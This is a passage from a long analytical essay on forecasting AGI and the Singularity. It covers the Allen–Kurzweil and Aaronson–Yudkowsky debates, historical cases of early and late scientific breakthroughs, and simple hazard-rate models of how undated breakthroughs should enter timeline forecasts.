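Allen and Greaves also wrote that science advances irregularly, with flashes of insight between long periods of slow laboratory work. Major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted", and now and then a new paradigm makes scientists reconsider what they thought they had settled. They concluded that such changes don't support the steady acceleration that Kurzweil's schedule depends on.

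This argument works well against Kurzweil. His forecast required the software to be ready by about 2029, and if it depends on discoveries that can't be scheduled, he had no good reason to be confident of that year. But the same premise doesn't support a late date, because the discoveries could also come earlier than predicted.

The unpredictability of scientific progress can make an early Singularity seem more or less likely, depending on what a person expected before. A neuroscientist who in 2011 expected a working theory of cognition in 2100, give or take twenty years, would have seen practically no chance of one by 2045. If the neuroscientist then learned that such predictions are often wrong by sixty years in either direction, a theory in the 2040s would become possible, and a Singularity by 2045 more likely. Kurzweil expected the software by about 2029, so the same lesson would lower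 his chance of success by 2045, because it adds late dates that he had ruled out. Allen and Greaves's long wait therefore has to come from the complexity brake and their sense of how much remained to be discovered.

The new paradigms that Allen and Greaves mention could delay the Singularity or bring it closer. They had in mind a setback, in which scientists discover that part of what they knew is wrong and have to rebuild. But a new paradigm can also free a field from a problem that everyone thought it had to solve first. Allen and Greaves themselves treated it as settled that intelligent software requires a theory of cognition.

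Kurzweil and his critics also meant different things by "paradigm". Engineers who replaced vacuum tubes with transistors wanted more calculations for less money, and they could measure every candidate against that goal. Researchers looking for a theory of the mind had no such measure, so they couldn't tell how much closer a promising idea had brought them, if at all. The record of computing hardware is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they would find the missing theory.

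### Kurzweil's rejoinder

Kurzweil replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since the article cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil had written the book to answer these objections, including the charge that software was "stuck in the mud" while hardware advanced quickly. Most of what follows comes from extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the blog Al Fin.

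Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil replied that most scientific laws aren't either, because they describe what emerges from a large number of smaller events. He gave the example of the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He argued that the overall trend in research is similarly smooth, even though nobody can predict a single project.

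The comparison works for the price of computation because thousands of separate projects contribute to it, so successes make up for failures. It fails if everything depends on one discovery, because predicting when somebody will find a particular missing idea is like predicting the path of one molecule.

Kurzweil answered the objection that such laws "work until they don't" by saying that Allen had confused a paradigm with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, but computers kept improving. The Al Fin post accused him of reasoning that because people have solved hard problems before, they will solve all future ones. That is a fair description of his case on software but a little unfair to his case on hardware, where he could name several candidates for the next paradigm.

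Kurzweil's best argument was that the brain's design is simpler than Allen thought. The design comes from the genome, which Kurzweil estimated to hold only tens of millions of bytes of information. If every neural circuit were unique, as Allen had claimed, describing the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. The brain has some 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify them one by one and must repeat a limited number of patterns. Kurzweil thought the cortex contains about a billion copies of a basic pattern-recognising mechanism. Learning then adds a great deal of information, but AI systems can learn too.

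This is a sound limit on how long the design can be, but a short design can still be hard to find, just as a short formula can take centuries to discover. The limit is consistent with how language models later developed, since the programs that define and train them are short compared with the billions of numbers they acquire from training data.

Finally, Kurzweil said he wanted to learn how the parts of the brain process information and borrow their methods, not simulate a whole brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. He added that AI research had already come a long way with little insight into how the brain does similar things. That remark is the reply's strongest point against Allen and Greaves, but he gave it little emphasis. A few days earlier, Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had said more bluntly that the Singularity "does not require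 understanding", arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they can't explain.

### Aaronson's centuries and Yudkowsky's answer

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had put human-level AI much further off than Allen and Greaves did. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) was not convinced that a Singularity would come before 2045, "or even 2300". If forced to guess, he would expect reaching human-level AI to be a slog of many more centuries or millennia, with an obvious potential for "black swans", rare and unforeseen events that change everything.

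His main reason was that researchers hadn't yet answered much easier questions that they would probably have to answer first. In his own field, people can often state a problem exactly but have no idea how to solve it. He had also worked on AI as a student, programming robots to play football, and had learned a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about the nature of intelligence. He also argued that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.

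In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that timescales that depend on fundamental breakthroughs are very hard to predict, and that Moore's law doesn't help predict them, but he replied that this isn't evidence that AI is far away. Anyone who doesn't know how to build AI will find that it feels hard, and will easily mistake that feeling for information about how long it will take. Astronomers can rule out a clever shortcut to making a star out of hydrogen because they know what it takes, but nobody understood AI well enough to rule one out there. Yudkowsky thought that flight and atomic energy had looked just as remote shortly before people achieved them, though Aaronson disputed this for atomic energy.

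Aaronson answered that he had offered only a guess, and that his real disagreement was with Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key". He thought AI had no single key but was more like cancer, a problem with "a million little keys" that open doors to rooms with more locked doors. If a million discoveries are missing, the lucky and unlucky ones average out, so slow progress so far is good evidence of slow progress to come, whereas it is almost no evidence of when a single missing discovery will arrive. Kurzweil's comparison with a gas also assumes a great many discoveries. He and Aaronson had much the same picture of discovery, but disagreed about how fast discoveries were being made.

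Other readers questioned the number. Michael Vassar could think of few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. In response, Aaronson restored the words about black swans that he had cut from his draft, and explained that his estimate assumed there would be none. He called this "far from a safe assumption". Readers can learn very little about the actual date from a forecast of centuries with that condition, because they also need to know how likely a black swan is.

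William Newman argued that since the Industrial Revolution, designers had usually worked out how to use new hardware within about a decade of getting it. To test this for AI, he suggested taking a problem that researchers have solved, such as face recognition or backgammon, and asking whether the program would have run well on computers more than ten years older. If not, researchers had been waiting for hardware. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power implied that affordable hardware that powerful would appear within the next decade. Adding another decade for the design gives about 2028. Newman thus reached nearly the same date as Kurzweil without assuming any progress in brain science.

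Aaronson has since changed his mind. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes a comment in which he admits that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". The theory that human-level AI would emerge once computers were powerful enough had struck him as one of the stupidest ideas he had ever heard. He used to explain that computing power wasn't "magical pixie dust". By 2022 he thought the theory contained more truth than almost anyone had imagined in 2000, although new ideas such as the transformer had also played a part.

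Aaronson wrote *On being wrong about AI* in December 2023, after critics dug up a 2009 conversation in which he told Yudkowsky that human-level AI might plausibly take thousands of years and that his uncertainty was "in the exponent". In his defence, he notes that Yudkowsky was also wrong, since Yudkowsky expected somebody to find a revolutionary key and the progress came from making neural networks larger. But Aaronson accepts that he was wrong to ask for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay much the same.

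If the uncertainty in Aaronson's 2009 forecast was really in the exponent, then a wait of 10 to 100 years was as likely as one of 100 to 1,000, or of 1,000 to 10,000. Spreading the probability evenly over the exponent gives human-level AI a one-in-three chance of arriving between 2019 and 2109, and a 10% chance of arriving between 2019 and 2029. Somebody who held those beliefs in 2009 had good reason to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within their lifetime, but Aaronson mistakenly focused on the thousands of years and neglected the decades. In late 2026, he wrote that the Singularity seemed to him to have already started.

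### Other reasons for a long wait

The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers in several parts of AI how far their own speciality had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, covering the full distance to human ability would take two to four centuries. Hanson expected people to match human ability sooner by copying brains into computers, perhaps within about a century.

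Hanson's method has the advantage of using a rate that somebody had estimated, but it depends on researchers knowing how much progress is needed in total. New Savanna's post illustrates the difficulty with a string of 10,000 Christmas lights that works only if every bulb is good. Engineers can count the bulbs they have replaced, but they don't know how many of the others are bad, so they can't tell whether they are nearly finished or have thousands to go. The post uses this argument against people who think AGI is close, but it applies equally to Hanson's percentages.

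In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told the writer Martin Ford that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2200. Brooks thought that people misjudge machines because they treat them like other people. A person who can caption a photograph of a Frisbee game also knows roughly how big a Frisbee is and that nobody can eat one. A program in 2018 could often write the caption but had none of this other knowledge. This was a good warning about the systems of the time, but it applies much less now that a single model can both write the caption and answer questions about Frisbees.

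Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that hardly anyone was working on human-level AI because there was little economic incentive to do so. Of all the arguments for a long wait, this one has held up worst. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both set out to build such systems, had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion.

The writer Kevin Kelly expected no Singularity "in your lifetime" because, as he argues in *Thinkism*, intelligence alone doesn't solve problems. Researchers also have to run experiments, and an experiment on human ageing takes years however clever its designer is. This argument is about how fast the world would change after superhuman AI arrives, so it is compatible with an early date for the AI itself. It is also weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can test an idea in seconds, and programming is part of what AI has to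 do to improve itself.

### What language models refuted

Allen and Greaves's argument depends on the premise that nobody can create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Language models have since reached broad competence without that understanding. Their developers train a large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, without writing down rules for grammar, arithmetic or common sense. Every wrong prediction leads to a small correction of the numbers, and abilities emerge that nobody designed. Aaronson observed in 2023 that researchers still understood too little about why this works to predict which abilities would appear at which network size. He wrote that the progress had been "almost entirely empirical".

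According to *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, an online discussion of Allen and Greaves's article, the two doubted that AI could infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. One participant thought that by the time AI could do this, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Language models have now been making inferences like that for years, and by Todd's account AI has apparently solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

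So brain science turned out not to be a bottleneck for this kind of software. The complexity brake may still describe brain science correctly, since neuroscientists have no complete theory of cognition today, just as Allen and Greaves expected. Building something from scratch was the successful route of the three that AI Impacts lists. Allen and Greaves had dismissed that route because AI research was making slow and irregular progress, which was a reasonable description in 2011.

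Kurzweil's predictions have held up better, though he was partly right for the wrong reason. He favored getting the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods, which isn't how language models came about. But his 2001 essay also proposed training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read all of the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s, which was at most a few years too early. Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, commented on Aaronson's 2023 post that Kurzweil's reasoning often seemed little more than extending curves, but that his predictions had turned out better than Norvig's own. Norvig was increasingly inclined to trust them.

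Allen and Greaves may still be right that hardware isn't enough to take AI from broad competence to being better than top experts at virtually everything. That may require ideas that nobody has yet. A version of the complexity brake could also apply to AI research, if each improvement takes more effort than the one before. Fast progress so far doesn't rule this out, because companies have increased their spending at the same time.

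Allen and Greaves's remark about breakthroughs has also held up. Neural networks began improving rapidly in about 2012, within roughly a year of their article, and hardly any expert had predicted it. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, recalled in a comment on Aaronson's 2023 post that researchers in 2010 thought they understood that theory reasonably well, and that it suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. He had thought radically new methods might take 100 or even 1,000 years.

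## Do scientific breakthroughs arrive earlier or later than experts expect?

Belkin's guess of 100 or even 1,000 years was too long by nearly the full amount, but other famous predictions about science have been too early. These stories also make it easy to confuse unpredictability, bias and practical effect. The date of a discovery can be impossible to predict even if experts don't consistently guess too early or too late, and if they do, anybody can correct for it. A discovery can also arrive decades earlier than expected and still make little practical difference for decades more.

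### Flight and nuclear power

In November 1908 Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France in Paris that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 "that man would not fly for fifty years". The brothers flew on 17 December 1903.

Wilbur made the prediction after a bad summer, when the brothers' 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. That autumn, at home in Ohio, they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes, and found that the published figures were wrong. Wilbur had predicted fifty years, but he and his brother obtained the knowledge they lacked in a few months of work. The fifty-year figure deserves little weight, because Wilbur recalled it seven years later, at a dinner, and in another account he said only that he had not expected flight in their lifetime.

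On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards, by his own account while crossing a London street, he thought of a way to get power from atoms.

Rutherford's laboratory split atoms by firing protons at them. Nuclei repel protons, so nearly all the protons missed, and the machine used far more energy than it released. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which nuclei do not repel. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more atoms, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the number is about 10²⁴, the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

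Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would behave this way. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium splits when neutrons strike it. Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi still put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

Rutherford had given no date, however, and he was right that firing protons at atoms was a hopeless way to generate power. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford privately took atomic energy more seriously and had advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it. The Chicago reactor produced only half a watt on its first day. No nuclear power station supplied a grid until 1954, so anyone at the lecture who expected none for twenty years would have been right.

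### Fusion power and an HIV vaccine

Fusion power has the opposite record. It would come from joining light nuclei, as the sun does, instead of splitting heavy ones. Many people have set target dates for it:

| Year | Who | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, president of the UN conference on atomic energy | A method of controlling fusion by 1975 | Missed |
| 1976 | US Energy Research and Development Administration | A demonstration power plant by 1990, on the best-funded of five plans | Congress did not fund that plan |
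| 1980 | US Congress | A demonstration plant around 2000 | Missed, without the money that the plan needed |
| 2006 | ITER, an international reactor project in France | First operation in 2016 | In 2024 ITER moved the start of research to 2034 |

Physicists in 1955 knew roughly how to get power from fusion. They had to heat hydrogen to about 100 million degrees and hold it in place with magnets, but they did not know how fast the heat would escape. The hot gas turned out to be unstable in many ways, and researchers often discovered a new instability only after building a machine that overcame the previous one.

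In December 2022, a fusion experiment in California that used lasers instead of magnets finally released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target, 3.15 megajoules against 2.05. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a fusion power station was still a long way off.

Some of the missed dates are weak evidence that physicists misjudged the science. The 1976 plan tied each date to a budget, and under its smallest budget, the work would never lead to a power plant. The United States spent about that much or less for most of the following decades. Bhabha didn't make his prediction conditional on a budget, so his missed date is stronger evidence of misjudgment.

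Medicine has a similar case in the HIV vaccine. On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in approximately two years". That was nearly right, because American researchers began testing one on people in 1987. People often misremember it as a promise of a finished vaccine by 1986. More than four decades later, no vaccine has worked well enough for regulators to approve it, and the most effective one in a large trial, in Thailand, cut infections by only 31%. A vaccine is hard to make because HIV changes its surface faster than the immune system can follow, and its genes stay hidden inside the patient's own cells. Hardly anyone clears the infection naturally, so researchers also have no successful immune response to copy.

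Meanwhile, drugs did much of what people had wanted from a vaccine. Drug combinations made AIDS treatable from 1996, and in 2025 US regulators approved a twice-yearly injection that prevents nearly all HIV infections. A forecast about the vaccine was therefore a poor guide to when doctors could control the disease.

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that somebody would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023.

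In these cases, the pessimists overlooked an idea and the optimists overlooked obstacles. These oversights are easy to see in hindsight, but they give little help with forecasting because nobody can count the ideas or obstacles they haven't thought of.

### Hilbert's three problems

David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his day, made both mistakes in a single lecture. In about 1920 he told students in Göttingen about three problems in number theory that look simple and are extremely hard:

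- **The Riemann hypothesis** (1859) is a statement about a function that governs the prime numbers. It implies that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a simple formula.
- **Fermat's last theorem** (1637) says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.
- **The transcendence of 2^√2** means that this number does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The number √2, for comparison, is not transcendental, because it solves x² − 2 = 0.

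| Problem | What Hilbert expected | When mathematicians proved it | Wait after the lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | He hoped to see a proof himself | 2026 | About 106 years |
| Fermat's last theorem | The youngest people present might see one | 1994 | About 74 years |
| Transcendence of 2^√2 | Nobody in the hall would see one | 1930 | About 10 years |

Hilbert expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved in his lifetime, but it remains unproved more than 80 years after his death in 1943. The proof that 2^√2 is transcendental came sooner than he expected. His guess that the youngest people in the hall might live to see Fermat's Last Theorem proved was reasonable, since an 18-year-old there would have been about 92 when Andrew Wiles completed the proof.

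The story rests on the memory of one student, Carl Ludwig Siegel, as Constance Reid tells it in her biography of Hilbert (quoted in Cosgrave, 2005, *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*). According to Reid, Siegel wrote to Hilbert about the new proof some ten years after the lecture and reminded him of it, and Hilbert answered with delight. That makes it unlikely that the story was invented, although Reid is also the source for the letter. The exact reversal is less remarkable than it looks, because a random ranking of three problems would be exactly backwards one time in six.

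Why was 2^√2 so much closer than Hilbert thought? In 1929 a young Russian mathematician, Aleksandr Gelfond, proved that a related family of numbers is transcendental. It includes e^π, for which Cosgrave sketches the proof:

1. Suppose that e^π is not transcendental. Then the function e^(πz) takes a non-transcendental value at every point a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. At 3 + 4i, for example, it equals e^π multiplied by itself three times.
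2. Build up the function from its values at these points, adding one term to a sum for each new point.
3. The function grows slowly enough that the later terms must have extremely small coefficients. But the coefficients come from non-transcendental numbers, and these can't be that small unless they are zero. So from some point on, every coefficient is zero.
4. A sum with finitely many terms of this kind is a polynomial, and e^(πz) is not one. The supposition must be false.

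George Pólya had published a similar argument in 1916, about functions that take whole-number values. So when Hilbert said that nobody present would live to see a proof, an important part of the method was already in print. Rodion Kuzmin extended Gelfond's work to 2^√2 in 1930. Siegel had also found a proof but refused to publish it because he expected Gelfond to find one himself.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of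 the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the logic. Two of those programs have been formally proved to be incapable of accepting a false proof.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that Lean checks show that the theorem is true without explaining why. Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If he is right, much of what the proof uses did not exist in 1920.

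Hilbert had based his hope on real recent progress, but he could not have known how much work remained. *The Singularity Is Far* compares such problems to peaks in fog. In it, Aaronson looks back at Fermat's last theorem and writes that even the greatest climbers could say nothing very useful about the distance to the top.

Forecasters in 2026 made the opposite mistake about the same theorem. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Metaculus forecasters in July still expected a proof in the 2040s. Just before the announcement, their forecast was about 2035. Mowshowitz thinks they really expected a proof somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026, because many of them don't update their old forecasts.

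Experts had little warning that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. In August, when Claude made progress on a related problem, Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". That may well have been accurate. Alpöge's timeline, summarised by Mowshowitz, starts with a result from OpenAI on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November, less than six weeks later. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the announcement was a huge surprise even to people who had followed AI's earlier successes in mathematics that year.

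### How unpredictable the dates are

Three problems from one lecture are too few to generalize from. AI Impacts looked at how long a larger set of well-known mathematical conjectures stayed open. The waits fit an exponential curve with a half-life of about 117 years, so half of the conjectures are still open after that time. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being proved or disproved in any given year, however long people have worked on it.

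Knowing that rate exactly would hardly help anyone predict when a conjecture will be settled. A new conjecture would have a 10% chance of being settled within 18 years and a 10% chance of staying open for more than 389. Two of Hilbert's three waits lie well inside that range. The shortest falls below it, but with three problems there is about a 16% chance that at least one is settled within a decade. The true waits are probably shorter than the curve suggests, because conjectures become famous partly by resisting proof, and most of those settled in a year or two never get onto a list.

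The rate can also change. Mowshowitz describes a test in which Claude had to estimate the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and considered anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. AI Impacts' half-life gives about 0.065% for 40 days, so Claude's estimate was close to the historical average. But that average comes from a time when only people looked for proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved in the last few months by AI systems or by people relying heavily on them. When Claude reviewed its answer, it said it should also have suspected that somebody was asking because a proof already existed.

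Within about a week of the surprising proof, a betting market's odds that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought the earlier odds were too low and the jump was an overreaction. Traders had almost no direct evidence about how far away a solution was, so news about a different problem could raise the price tenfold.

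### Whether the errors lean one way

People still tell the stories of Wright, Rutherford and Hilbert because the dates were surprising. Few people retell the forecast for the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished in 2003. To estimate fairly whether experts tend to predict breakthroughs too early or too late, we have to start from a list of predictions written down before anyone knew the outcomes.

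Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century, including personal pagers, home video recording, human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night. In an assessment that Richard Albright published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2002, reviewers judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of those in computing and communications had arrived on time, but fewer than 50% had in every other field.

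Albright attributed the difference to long, steady trends in the cost and performance of computers and communications. Kahn and Wiener could extend those trends and ask what cheaper computing would make possible. They had no such trend for hibernation, which depended on biological discoveries that nobody has made yet. This supports both Kurzweil's confidence in his hardware curve and his critics' complaint that the curve did not cover software.

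The study cannot establish whether experts generally expect breakthroughs too early, because its design can reveal errors only in that direction. A list of things predicted to happen by 2000 is wrong only when something on it fails to happen by then, and inventions missing from the list do not count as errors. A list of things that experts called impossible would have the opposite flaw. To measure whether experts tend to be too early or too late, a study would need dated forecasts for a fixed set of goals, including ones most experts considered remote, and then decades of waiting. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed long-range forecasting in 2019 and found that most old forecasts were too vague to score or came without probabilities.

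Some narrower corrections to forecasts are easier to defend. People who run research programmes need money and enthusiasm, so they have a reason to promise early dates, as fusion's planners did. Forecasts based on existing methods tend to be too late if someone is about to find a better one. AI forecasts have also been both too early and too late. None of this justifies moving a date earlier or later merely because it depends on a breakthrough.

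### Whether a discovery causes a jump

Even a discovery that comes decades early may change little at first. The Wrights' first flight in 1903 covered 37 metres in 12 seconds, a ground speed of about 11 kilometres an hour. Pilots first flew nonstop across the Atlantic in 1919, and airlines began regular passenger flights across it only in 1939.

AI Impacts searched for sudden jumps, or discontinuities, in 37 technological trends, such as the speed of Atlantic crossings or the length of bridges. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a speed record has been rising by 2 kilometres an hour each year, and a new machine beats the expected record by 30 kilometres an hour, the jump is a discontinuity of 15 years. AI Impacts counted a discontinuity as large if it was at least 100 years.

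AI Impacts found ten clear cases of that size. Three were enormous constructions: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge. Four were ways of crossing the Atlantic, each far faster than anything before it: two telegraph cables, the 1919 flight and the first intercontinental missiles. The others were a German gun of 1918 that fired shells to a record height, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Ten in 37 trends overstates how common such jumps are, since AI Impacts chose many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump in them.

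Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor came soon after a new scientific discovery. Most of the others came from building something much bigger or from using known principles in a new place. The Wrights' discovery appears on the list only sixteen years later, when aircraft became good enough to compete with ships. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 show just one jump of more than ten years' progress, in 1956.

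Nuclear weapons are the strongest example of a discovery that produced a large improvement immediately. The energy released per kilogram of explosive rose in a single step by as much as it would have in thousands of years at the earlier rate. Splitting uranium releases millions of times more energy per atom than a chemical reaction, so even a crude nuclear device was bound to beat the best chemical one, whereas a flying machine had no comparable advantage over a train.

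Superconductors show that a jump in one measure may not carry over to others. These materials conduct electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Between 1986 and 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from 23 to 93 degrees above absolute zero, warm enough to use cheap liquid nitrogen for cooling. But the new materials were brittle and hard to make into wire, and nearly forty years later ordinary power lines still do not use them.

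A new paradigm in AI could follow any of these courses. With wartime government funding, physicists and engineers went from splitting uranium to building a bomb in under seven years. The first non-stop Atlantic crossing by plane came sixteen years after the first flight. If someone discovered a new AI paradigm in 2030, the same delays would put its large effects in about 2037 or 2046.

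## How should a breakthrough that nobody can date enter a forecast?

A forecaster who can't say when a breakthrough will come can still assign a probability to it coming in each future year. An argument by the philosopher Karl Popper seems to rule out even that. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, which no scientific method can predict. He reasoned that such a prediction would contradict itself, since if we knew today what we will only discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. If a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe one to answer, and has then invented it.

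This shows that nobody can predict the content of a discovery, but a forecaster can still describe a discovery by the problem it would solve. In 1920 Hilbert knew what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to establish, so he could have given odds on its date without knowing how the proof would go. Similarly, an insurer can price fire cover without knowing which houses will burn. Popper also allowed that a social theory could be used to predict what would happen under stated conditions.

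Some breakthroughs solve problems that nobody has yet formulated. A forecaster can still describe them by their effects, for instance as "any method that gets the same performance from a hundredth of the computation". Odds on such a loosely described breakthrough are less reliable because it is harder to tell which past discoveries resemble it.

### One breakthrough or three

The simplest way to turn such odds into dates uses a hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that AGI needs one missing breakthrough and that the hazard rate is constant at about 2% a year, so that the average wait is 50 years. The chance that the breakthrough is still missing after t years is then

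e^(−t/50).

This falls to one half when t is 50 × ln 2, or about 35 years, which is the median. The breakthrough has a 10% chance of coming within about 5 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 115. As with the mathematical conjectures, the date is very uncertain even when the rate is known exactly.

Because the hazard rate is constant, the median will still be 35 years away after ten years without the breakthrough. The most likely year is always the next one, because the breakthrough can happen in a later year only if nobody finds it before then.

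Now suppose AGI needs three breakthroughs, one after another, and the average total wait is still 50 years, or about 17 years for each.

| What is missing | 10% chance within | Median | 90% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 5 years | 35 years | 115 years | 9.5% |
| Three in succession | 18 years | 45 years | 89 years | 0.4% |

The range is narrower because short and long waits tend to offset each other. For three breakthroughs to arrive within five years, each has to come unusually early. If one takes forty years, the other two will probably take less, so very long totals are rarer too. With n equal steps, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, is 50/√n years, which gives 50 years for one step and 29 for three.

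If AI needed a million successive steps, like the "million little keys" in Aaronson's comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, and the average total time was still 50 years, the standard deviation would be about 18 days. Nobody should believe a forecast that precise. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the forecaster knows the number of steps and their average length, and in practice the forecaster knows neither.

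The 50-year total for the three steps in the table is also an assumption. If each step took 50 years on average, the median time for all three would be about 134 years.

### Shortcuts and requirements

Researchers can pursue breakthroughs in parallel. Suppose they are working on two ideas, say a way for models to keep learning after their training ends and a far more efficient network design. The two efforts are independent, and each has a constant hazard rate and an average wait of 75 years. Either idea alone has a median wait of 52 years.

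If either idea is enough for AGI, their hazard rates add, so the chance of success each year doubles. The average wait falls to 37.5 years and the median to 26.

If AGI needs both, and researchers work on them in parallel, the chance that both are finished after t years is

(1 − e^(−t/75))².

The chance of having both ideas reaches 50% only after about 92 years. If nobody can start on the second idea until the first is finished, the median is 126 years.

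People who say that new paradigms shorten timelines are thinking of shortcuts, where either the new idea or an existing one is enough. Learning that a new idea is required should push a forecast later. This is easy to miss because every sensible forecast moves earlier when somebody finds the required idea, but only because the forecasts had allowed for the possibility of a long wait.

These figures assume the two ideas are independent. If both need the same funding or the same chips, they will tend to succeed or fail together. A second route then shortens the median wait by less, and a second requirement lengthens it by less. If the two ideas always arrive together, the median is 52 years in both cases.

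### What today's forecast already contains

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a particular breakthrough by the end of 2030. If it comes, she gives the Singularity an 80% chance of happening by 2040, and if it doesn't, 20%. Her forecast today has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%.

Her forecast rises by 48 points to 80% if the breakthrough comes and falls by 12 points to 20% if it doesn't. The rise is four times as large as the fall but a quarter as likely, so she should expect an average change of zero. Yudkowsky called this rule conservation of expected evidence. Its logic is close to Popper's: if you know that tomorrow's evidence will on balance make you more confident, you should be more confident today.

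Half of the 32% forecast comes from the possibility of a breakthrough, so it is a mistake to object that the forecast leaves that possibility out. It would also be a mistake for the forecaster to say "20%, but a breakthrough could change everything", since 20% is her forecast only for the case where no breakthrough comes.

The absence of a breakthrough is also evidence. If the hazard rate is constant and no breakthrough has happened by the end of 2028, the forecast should have fallen to about 26%. Forecasters who revise only after dramatic events will miss this gradual decline, and over the years their predicted dates will become too early.

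The rule also limits how often large jumps should happen. For example, the betting odds on P versus NP jumped from 5% to more than 50% after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the 5% was coherent, traders could have given such a jump at most a 10% chance, because a 10% chance of reaching 50% already accounts for the whole 5%. One jump doesn't prove that the original odds were too low, but a pattern of tenfold jumps in similar odds would.

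Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners choose triggers for reassessment in advance, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. This is good practice because people are bad at noticing gradual change. But a planner who thinks a trigger is likely to occur next year should revise most of the forecast now.

### When nobody knows the hazard rate

So far the hazard rate has been given, but forecasters have to estimate it, and historical frequencies, such as the roughly 0.6% a year at which mathematicians have settled well-known conjectures, may not apply to AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to make an estimate without detailed knowledge of AI. He considered what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had received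 only yearly figures on the effort going into the field and the news that nobody has built AGI yet.

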